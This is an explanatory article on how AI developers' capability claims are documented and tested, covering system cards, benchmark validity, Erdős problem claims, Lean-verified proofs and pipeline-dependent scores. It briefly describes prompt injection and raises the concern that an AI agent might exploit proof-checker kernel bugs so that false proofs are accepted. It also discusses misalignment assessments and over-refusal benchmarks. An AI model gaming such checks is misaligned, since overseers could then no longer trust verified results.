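# Capability claims for large language models: how they are documented, disputed and tested before release

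## What developers publish when they release a model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. This lets it answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long jobs on a computer by itself. When a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a new model, it also publishes documents saying what the model can and cannot do, and why the company considers the release safe. A statement that a model can or cannot do a kind of task is a capability claim. Customers use these claims to choose products, but most of the evidence comes from tests that the developer ran or selected.

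### The documents

Developers spread their claims over five kinds of document, and it helps to know which one a sentence comes from before leaning on it.

| Document | Who writes it, and for whom | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | The developer's product and communications staff, for customers and the press | Headline abilities, a table of selected scores, testimonials, prices |
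| System card (some developers call it a model card) | The developer's research and safety teams, for researchers, regulators and careful customers | Abilities, limits, safety tests, safeguards |
| Technical report | The developer's researchers, for other researchers | How the team built or tested something, with methods and results |
| Risk report | The developer's safety staff, for regulators and the public | Possible routes to serious harm, the evidence on each, the safeguards, the risk that remains |
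| Safety framework | The company itself, as a standing policy | Levels of dangerous ability, and the safeguards each level calls for |

Most people see only the launch post. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, posted on November 9, 2026, is typical. It opens with achievements from testing before release, including a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours, and three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch. It then covers scores, safety, data privacy and prices. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is offered to vetted users.

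Developers publish the detail in a system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the card for these two models section by section. The card covers training, the tests that Anthropic's safety policy requires, skill at cyberattacks, safeguards against harmful requests, and safety when the model acts as an agent. A long section then covers alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers and users intend. The card also includes an assessment of the model's welfare and findings from two outside bodies, the evaluation group METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

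Cards can change after release. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. The company fixed incorrect model names in several figures and corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max effort" to "high effort". These corrections are small, but they are a reason to note the version date when quoting a card.

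The chain of reasoning starts with the developer's safety framework. Samadi (2026) describes OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*. OpenAI sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Before a release, staff run the tests and compile the results, along with anything that affects their interpretation, for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The company then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a model that reaches the "high" level needs adequate safeguards before release. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, puts more weight on written argument, which Anthropic has to make in its risk report.

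Developers can publish a risk verdict in one document and the reasons for it in another. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". It had discussed the risk more fully in an August risk report, where it tied its greater uncertainty to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. People disagree about how mechanical the thresholds are. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic makes the marginal calls on "vibes". He says it gathers a lot of data, the numbers rise, and then people decide, though he thinks most of the decisions are good.

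### How the cards grew

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, before the current generation of chatbots. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* described a short document to go with each trained model, giving its intended uses, how its makers tested it, and how well it worked for different groups of people, for instance by age, race or sex. The paper's two examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, which a short document could cover because each did only one thing.

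When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report with many exam and benchmark scores but withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. An accompanying system card described the harms that more than 50 outside experts had probed for and what OpenAI had done about them. Much of the card covered the policies and filters around the model.

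Since then the cards have grown longer. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, the card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had six pages of assessment. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had more than 200, including a psychologist's analysis and a section on how the model responds to an irritating, repetitive prompt. Bike4Mind's archive entry *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* lists the June 2026 card for those models at 319 pages.

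Anthropic's system cards are unusually long. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards from several developers, about 476,000 words in all. The system cards averaged some 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card, for its September 2026 flagship GPT-6 Astra, was shorter than the overall average, at 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index by the same group. Google's documents are hard to compare by length because Google divides the material differently. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it published a brief model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework.

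A card's length is a poor guide to its content. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards consist mainly of capability benchmarks, while others give far more space to safety tests or the decision to release. Developers report anywhere from a handful of measurements to dozens. Even when two companies both publish long tables of results, they may have run very few of the same tests in the same way.

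### Benchmarks, scores, harnesses and budgets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a score is the number the rule produces, often the percentage of tasks solved.

A model needs other software to take most modern benchmarks. To repair a program, for example, it has to open files, run commands and see the results, and the software must pass along its instructions. This software is called a harness, and it includes prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses that the companies also sell as products. A published coding score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

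The budget is the limit on the attempts, time, money or tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) that a model may use. Developers now sell most models with an effort setting, from low to "max", which governs how long the model reasons before it answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index, the highest of any model. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that over nine sets of tests the model produced 275 million tokens, almost four times the median for competing systems, and the average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54. A customer limited to two minutes and a dollar per task should not expect the same performance.

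### Three kinds of claim

Release documents mix claims of different kinds, often within a paragraph, and each kind needs its own evidence.

Some claims are only that a model can do a task. One success under honest conditions shows that the model can do it at least once, and repeated trials show how reliably. If a proof checker accepts a formal proof that the model wrote, for example, there is little left to dispute. A claim that a model cannot do something is much harder to support, because a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and Samadi notes that OpenAI's framework treats a single round of it as giving a lower bound on ability. Testers may later find a better harness that raises this bound.

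Other claims are comparisons. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the company's new flagship as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) called that pair "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work". A comparison requires testing the models on the same tasks with comparable harnesses and budgets, and launch tables do not always meet that standard. For the 5.2 models, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, found that one of the two Claude models came first on 13 of 15 lines. But several lines had no score for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's newest model, so it could not have come first on them. On one cybersecurity test, the companies had used different tasks.

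The third sort of claim is that safeguards hold. This claim covers the model together with its training to refuse, the filters that screen requests and answers, the monitoring, and the rules about who gets access. Samadi points out that a company which shows only results with the safeguards switched on invites readers to credit the model with safety that comes from the filters. The value of a result also depends on how strong the attacks were and how skilled the people attempting them were. Samadi cites a Google DeepMind report on prompt injection, a technique in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. According to the report, testing a defense with attacks that weren't adapted to it could produce false confidence.

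### What "unproven" means

A claim is unproven when the published evidence does not establish it. Many unproven claims are probably true. Calling a claim false also requires evidence, such as a fair test that the model fails. Critics of AI companies sometimes conclude that a claim is false because the company hasn't shown it to be true. This goes beyond the evidence, as companies do when they turn a test score into a slogan. A claim can be unproven in four ways, which call for different responses.

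A developer may publish a claim it has never tested. In the June 2026 launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that an automated alignment assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5. It then wrote that Fable 5's level "will be similar", since the two share an underlying model. That inference is sensible and very likely right, but a measurement of Fable 5 itself would be better.

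More often a test exists, but it measures something narrower than the claim. OpenAI wrote that Astra handles demanding professional work "with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Free Systems, summarizing the same release, observed that Astra still left substantial work unfinished on tests of business processes. A label can also be broader than the result behind it. As Samadi recounts, OpenAI rated its earlier model GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion, although the model's text had crossed the line from low to medium only "marginally" and its voice had stayed on the low side. Both cases raise the question of validity, which is whether a result supports the meaning people give it.

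Then there are tests whose results outsiders cannot check. In the same June launch post, Anthropic described a model that Mythos 5 had trained with only high-level human input. It had outperformed a model recently published in the journal *Science*, the company wrote, while being 100 times smaller. Anthropic intended to publish the results "in the coming months", and until it did, readers had the company's word. (Some models come out with no card at all, which leaves even less to examine.)

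Finally, someone may repeat a test and get a different score. Fable 5 refused many science questions because of its safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the outside tester Vals AI had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions Fable 5 refused. This gave a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, which ranked second. When refusals were counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th, though the score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Both GPQA scores are valid, but the higher one measures Fable 5 with a second model answering what it refuses, while the lower one measures Fable 5 alone with its safeguards on. A claim that Fable 5 "scores 93% on graduate science" is unproven until someone specifies which setup is meant. The lower score does not show that the model lacks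 the knowledge.

### Tracing one number: 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0

In Anthropic's launch comparison of November 9, 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. Franzen gives the rivals' scores as 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The source of the 49.1% figure does not support two conclusions a hurried reader will draw from it: that Fable 5.2 can do about half of all programming work, and that it is clearly the best model at it.

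The FrontierCode benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent named Devin. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A maintainer decides whether a proposed change, or patch, goes into a project. FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept the patch, which is a stricter test than whether the code runs.

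Cognition has an interest in FrontierCode's results because it also makes models. It reported in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that its own SWE-2 scored 50.0% on the main part of the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Fable 5.1. On version 2.0, however, SWE-2 dropped to 23.9% and fell behind Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0, all of which it had beaten on version 1.1. That drop makes it unlikely that Cognition skewed the new version toward its own model.

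What does 49.1% measure? Cognition largely kept the method that Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, set out for version 1.0. Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are blockers, the faults for which a maintainer would refuse the patch outright. A patch that fails any blocker gets zero. A patch that clears them all gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Over *N* attempts, then,

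$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,q_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ clears every blocker and 0 if it does not, and $q_i$ is the share of the criteria, by weight, that the patch meets. Since $q_i$ is never more than 1, the score can never exceed the pass rate, the fraction of attempts that clear the blockers. So Fable 5.2 cleared the blockers in at least 49.1% of its attempts. If its passing patches earned 80% of the available weight on average (an invented figure, for illustration), the pass rate would be about 61%. Read this way the number is kinder to the model than the hurried reading, although it covers only the hard tasks that these maintainers chose to write.

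Grading on the benchmark also involves a good deal of judgment. Lu and colleagues describe one sample task, in which the model must route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaved identically, but the patch failed because it relied on two output channels staying the same, which a later change might break. Many maintainers would agree with that decision, and some would not mind the patch. Other criteria have no fixed answer to compare with, so a language model grades the patch's quality, and on complex tasks another model adapts the tests to fit the solution. Cognition says the benchmark's error rate is well below that of rival benchmarks, but it describes the advantage in one place as 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench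 Pro and in another as 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", which are different quantities.

It is less clear who ran the test on Fable 5.2. The score cannot come from Cognition's October article, because the model appeared 13 days later. Cognition has opened the evaluation to all model developers, so either Cognition or Anthropic could have run it. Anthropic most likely took Astra's 42.8% from Cognition, which published the same figure in October. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, a public leaderboard for the previous version of the test, lists Cognition as the evaluator of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Claude Code as the harness. If the same arrangement held in November, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% using Anthropic's own software.

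Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 ran at "Xhigh" effort and Carbon at "Medium". The comparison may still be fair, because under the version 1.0 rules the evaluator runs a model five times at every effort level and reports the level with the best average. More effort does not always help. The top entry that LLM Reference lists for version 1.1 is Opus 5.5 at Medium, and Fable 5.2 did worse at Max than at Xhigh. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task at Max and $6.72 at High. Opus 5.5 nearly matched Fable 5.2's High score when run at Max, for $12.82 per task. These price differences probably matter more to a paying user than the gap between 49.1% and 42.8%.

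In an afternoon, a reader can confirm that the benchmark existed before the model did, read most of the grading rules, work through the sample task and match Astra's score to Cognition's table. These checks are enough to take the 49.1% seriously as a result on this test, but they do not show whether Fable 5.2 would do as well on a private company's code, or whether Astra would still trail in a different harness. Outsiders cannot rerun the test because Cognition keeps the tasks private. If the tasks entered the training data of future models, those models could answer from memory.

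## When a test score supports a claim about ability

Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode records how it did on tasks that a few open-source maintainers wrote. Hardly anyone needs those particular tasks done. Customers look at the score because they take it as a sign of programming skill, and they expect the same skill to turn up in their own work. That step from a number to an ability is an argument with four premises:

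1. The model scored *s* on these items.
2. The items represent a wider domain of tasks.
3. Success on the items depends on the named ability and not on something else.
4. The ability carries over to real use.

If any of these fails, the score can be perfectly accurate and the claim still unproven.

### Objections and replies

The score itself is partly luck. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, and the questions are a random draw from a large pool, the standard error of the score is

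$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 90% on 448 questions has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a two-point lead over a rival may well be due to chance. The harness (the software that runs the test) and contamination (test questions in the training data) can change a score by much more. A developer can respond by repeating the test and publishing the setup, though the score then describes only how the model performs in that setup.

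The second premise is hard to support because nobody draws test items at random from everything programmers or scientists do. Test writers favor tasks that are quick to state and easy to grade. For example, the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind have become an informal benchmark for AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), most of them are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas of mathematics. The usual remedy is to have experts compare the test items with the field and identify what the test leaves out. The score can then still support a claim about the parts the test covers.

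A model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. It may remember the answer, or eliminate three bad options out of four. Testers can reword the items until the shortcut stops working, or compare the results with those of other tests. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a less demanding approach, taken from the psychologists Lissitz and Samuelsen. If scores on one test reliably predict scores on another, people can use the first to forecast the second without settling what either measures. This is enough for a buyer with a specific job in mind, but it doesn't support a developer's claim that its model can reason.

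Finally, real work is messier than a test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper about testing AI agents, cites evidence from Meimandi and colleagues that such tests systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them. Still, abilities sometimes carry over to real work, and further than cautious people expect. AI models did surprisingly well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that this didn't necessarily mean the models could do research, since Olympiad problems have known answers. Mathematicians who then tried the models on research found that they could help produce new results. The Olympiad results hadn't proved the claim about research, but it would have been wrong to call it false.

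### Matching the claim to the test

Salaudeen and colleagues at MIT, Stanford and Cornell Tech have developed a procedure to address these worries. Its central idea is that validity belongs to a claim and its evidence together. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A score that is good evidence for a modest claim can therefore be poor evidence for a more ambitious one.

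*Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the procedure to three questions for policymakers: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? The first question requires deciding whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something the developer can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular linear algebra textbook. A construct, such as "mathematical reasoning", has to be inferred from other things that can be measured.

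The further a claim about ability goes beyond what a test measured, the more evidence it needs. One paper gives the example of a system that solves Olympiad problems accurately. The paper treats it as a small inference that the system can answer textbook questions on linear algebra, and a very large one that it reasons like a human expert. The first inference is larger than the paper suggests. Its justification is that Olympiad problems often involve linear algebra, but the contest is for school students, who can manage without any. Researchers could check the inference by giving models both tests and seeing whether the scores correlate.

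The framework has five kinds of validity. The table applies each to a model with a high Olympiad score.

| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the subject of the claim? | The Olympiad has no statistics, so a high score is thin evidence about mathematics as a whole |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with an accepted measure, or predict one? | Models with higher Olympiad scores also do better on university exams |
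| Construct | Does the test capture the abstract ability, all of it and nothing else? | A model that has memorized old solutions can score well without reasoning |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | The model still succeeds when a user states the problem loosely |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Laboratories chase Olympiad scores and neglect other kinds of reasoning |

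Content and external validity always matter. Criterion validity matters most when a developer measures one thing and makes a claim about another measurable thing. If the claim is instead about a construct, which can't be measured directly, construct validity matters most. Construct validity requires that the test's components relate to each other as the theory of the ability predicts (structural validity), that scores correlate with those on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and that they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

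It is easier to show that a test score supports a claim about ability for people than for AI models. Psychologists have a rough account of how human abilities relate to one another and to test scores, which lets them connect a mental arithmetic test with working memory, for example. Researchers have no agreed account of this kind for AI. Consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test, differs from the other kinds of validity because those effects have no bearing on whether the model has the ability. A test can measure an ability perfectly and still do harm when managers misuse the score.

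### GPQA: one score and three claims

Salaudeen and colleagues examined one benchmark in detail, GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and even experts with PhDs answer only 65% correctly. Developers have used GPQA to support claims of very different scope, and in 2024 Anthropic presented GPQA scores as a measure of graduate-level reasoning.

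The narrowest claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The authors find it mostly supported. Experts wrote the questions, and the gap between expert and non-expert scores suggests that answering them takes specialized knowledge. The questions may neglect some subfields, which should be checked. The authors' policy brief and paper disagree about external validity. The brief credits GPQA with showing that results generalize to other graduate-level assessments, while the paper calls this unverified because nobody had compared GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. The paper's position is more careful, and under it the claim still holds for questions like those in GPQA.

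A broader claim is that the model can accurately answer specialized graduate-level questions across the sciences, in any format. The paper calls for more evidence than GPQA provides to support this claim. GPQA has no medicine or engineering questions, and its multiple-choice format may miss deeper analysis because the right answer is always among the options. The paper suggests adding fields and open-ended questions, checking GPQA scores against real graduate exams, and tracking how high-scoring models later perform on scientific work.

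GPQA largely fails to support the broadest claim, that the model has general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond any human specialty. The benchmark can't show whether a high score comes from reasoning, extensive scientific knowledge, or memorized similar questions. The authors would want GPQA scores to agree with those from dedicated reasoning tests, and the model to do well on logic puzzles and philosophical arguments. They would also use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which items rise and fall together, to separate reasoning from memory.

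A model that scores 90% on GPQA has beaten the experts' 65%, but this doesn't show that it is better than scientists at their work, which isn't answering multiple-choice questions. A hospital that wanted to rely on the score for diagnosis would have to show that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, that diagnosis depends on the same reasoning, and that the result holds with real patients.

The authors call their ratings subjective, and for simplicity they used only the evidence in the original GPQA paper. Their verdict is therefore limited to what GPQA can show. Current models may reason very well, but demonstrating that would require other evidence.

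### Do tests of the same ability agree?

Convergent and discriminant validity can be tested with data, given enough models and benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gathered 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Angelina Wang and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both this paper and the validity framework. The team labeled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured. Seventeen covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety concepts such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The team then dropped four benchmarks on which the best models' scores were bunched near the top and four on which the rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers.

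For every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they compared how the two ranked the models, using the Spearman correlation. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Two reasoning benchmarks should correlate strongly with each other and less strongly with a knowledge benchmark.

The capability benchmarks with the same label agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks that had other labels. Only the summarization benchmarks were distinct from the rest.

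The researchers also looked at individual questions, using a standard model from educational testing. It gives each AI model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and sets the chance of a right answer at

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

They fitted this twice for each pair of benchmarks, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a version gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so the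 tests of reasoning differed from one another slightly more than they differed from tests of knowledge.

The method can detect a real difference between concepts. Models that are good at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Pairing a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal benchmark gave a gain of 0.062, the largest between any two concepts.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave inconsistent results. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviors, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made. But a good result on one bias test doesn't show that a model would do well on another.

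BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, may hardly measure bias at all. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model with a stereotype about men might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for recent commercial releases, so some of the progress they report on bias may be progress in reasoning.

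Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did when the researchers estimated both effects together. Benchmarks in which another language model grades free-form answers mostly formed their own group, whatever they were supposed to measure.

A good objection to the result on reasoning and knowledge is that the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Among children aged six to sixteen, reading scores similarly track arithmetic scores closely because older children are better at both, even though reading and arithmetic are different skills. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. They also left out tasks with more than one turn, so their findings don't directly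 cover the long coding and office tasks that now fill launch posts. For the question-and-answer tests they did cover, a buyer can learn little from the label "reasoning" beyond the fact that stronger models score higher.

### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 OpenAI staff made a claim about mathematics that was discredited within days. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. According to Scientific American, another mathematician, Mehtaab Sawhney, asked ChatGPT about a problem listed as open, and it cited a paper that had solved it. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave to work at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

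Sellke correctly described the ten problems as "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with the solution. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that the post was taken down and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized.

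The count of ten was correct, and so was the status of each problem on the website. Weil's mistake was in the third premise, where he named the wrong ability. GPT-5 had found existing papers, which a very good librarian could do, but Weil described this as work that only a mathematician could do. His claim was false, not merely unproven, because the earlier papers were publicly available. Bloom thought the literature search was impressive in its own right.

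The same mistake was made on Christmas morning. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. But by January 4, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, number 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. So within three months, the October embarrassment could no longer be taken as proof that language models couldn't solve open Erdős problems. In May an internal OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946.

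### Proofs that anyone can check

The strongest claims of 2026 rest on a different kind of evidence, formal proof. A formal proof has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is both a language for writing such proofs and the software that checks them.

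On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no paper, only Lean code, which ran to 17 million lines. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

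The volunteers had to establish four things. The formal statement had to match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The code had to compile, and dozens of people compiled it. The theorem that the code proved had to be that same statement, which two independent tools confirmed. The proof also could not depend on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, so several other checkers, written in different programming languages, checked it too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner wrote one of these checkers, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. AI had become very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026, and people worried that an AI agent might exploit one, though Breitner has yet to see an agent try this without being asked.

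None of these checks required access to Claude. Someone who distrusts what Anthropic publishes can download the code and run them, which is impossible with a score on a private benchmark.

Even when a proof is "checked in Lean", someone still has to check that the Lean code states the same result as the paper. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, warns that in many cases nobody had yet checked this match systematically. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Buzzard counts about 38 theorems out of 290 for which the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of the papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never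 said that the code covered the headline result, so a reader who assumes it does is responsible for that mistake.

A proof checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is new. If Barreto and Price had formalized their Christmas proof, Lean would have accepted it regardless of the 1977 paper. Nor does the checker show who did the thinking. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. According to a Quanta report summarized in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), this work took months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. OpenAI put the average at three hours of work per result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification*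 (2026). The accuracy of these accounts affects claims about how independently the AI worked, but not whether the theorems hold.

### Doing it once and doing it reliably

Even when the AI did all the work, a valid proof shows only that the system succeeded at least once. It doesn't show how many attempts failed. If a system solves a fraction $p$ of the problems it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

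$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1% and $n$ at 300, the chance of at least one success is 95%. A company whose system fails 99 times in 100 can therefore be almost sure of having a success to announce, as long as it tries enough problems. Its announcement would look the same as one from a company whose system nearly always succeeds.

People seldom publish their failures, which the mathematician Terence Tao calls one of the biggest biases in judging how often AI tools succeed. Those who get nowhere on an open problem have little reason to say so, and if they do, the news rarely spreads. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports on a database that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built to track failures along with successes. The success rate in that database was 1 to 2%.

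Google DeepMind has also reported how many problems its systems tried, and Quanta Magazine gives the figures for two teams. In January 2026 one team ran a Gemini system on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another team's agent solved nine out of 353, or 2.5%, at a "per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars". If that is the cost of each problem tried, rather than each problem solved, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or over $10,000.

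These rates are probably too low for the models of December 2026, and they would be hard to update fairly because the easier problems are solved first. An average rate also doesn't show how results vary between problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* describes a list of caveats in which Tao says that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by "several orders of magnitude", and that many of the easier ones have had little serious study. A system with a 2% success rate may solve a few problems every time and never solve the rest. Checking this would require running it repeatedly on the same problems as well as on new ones. OpenAI's 722 papers can't be turned into a success rate without the number of problems its models tried.

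Showing that a system is reliable takes far more evidence than showing that it can succeed. Suppose a developer claims that its agent completes a certain kind of task at least 99% of the time. To support this claim with 95% confidence, the developer needs the agent to succeed on 299 randomly drawn tasks of that kind in a row, since an agent that succeeded exactly 99% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of doing so. If the agent fails once or twice, the developer needs to test it on more tasks.

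How much the success rate matters depends on whether someone can recognize the failures. A mathematician with a proof checker can tolerate a 2% success rate because the checker rejects the bad proofs. Someone who asks the same model for tax advice has no such check and will probably act on whatever answer they get. For them, a single success, however brilliant, is very little evidence that the next answer will be right.

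## How the test setup changes the score

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval, a multiple-choice cybersecurity test with 2,189 questions, and 81.4% after researchers changed the limit on answer length. SecEval's software allowed five tokens per answer, which is enough to name an option, but Microsoft's Azure service, through which the researchers reached GPT-5.4, rejects any limit below 16 tokens. Every question therefore produced an error message, and the 0.3% came from messages that happened to contain the right letter.

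Anyone would be suspicious of that 0.3%. A faulty setting that cost the model five points would be much harder to notice. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, traced the error as part of an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They write the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as a chain of steps:

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

In the formula, from the inside out, the questions $D$ go into a prompt $P$, the model answers under settings $I$, software extracts and marks the answers ($E$), and a final rule $A$ combines the marks into one number. The model is one term in the formula, and people choose all the others. A launch table usually gives only the final number, so a reader who sees one model two points ahead of another can't tell which step caused the gap.

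### The harness

A better harness usually raises a score. A harness that retries failed steps and keeps track of earlier work can let a model finish a long task that it would never finish in a simpler harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), guidance for outside testers published on May 29, gives an example from the company's simulated cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long session as the model's working space fills up, so a test without compaction would have understated what the model could do.

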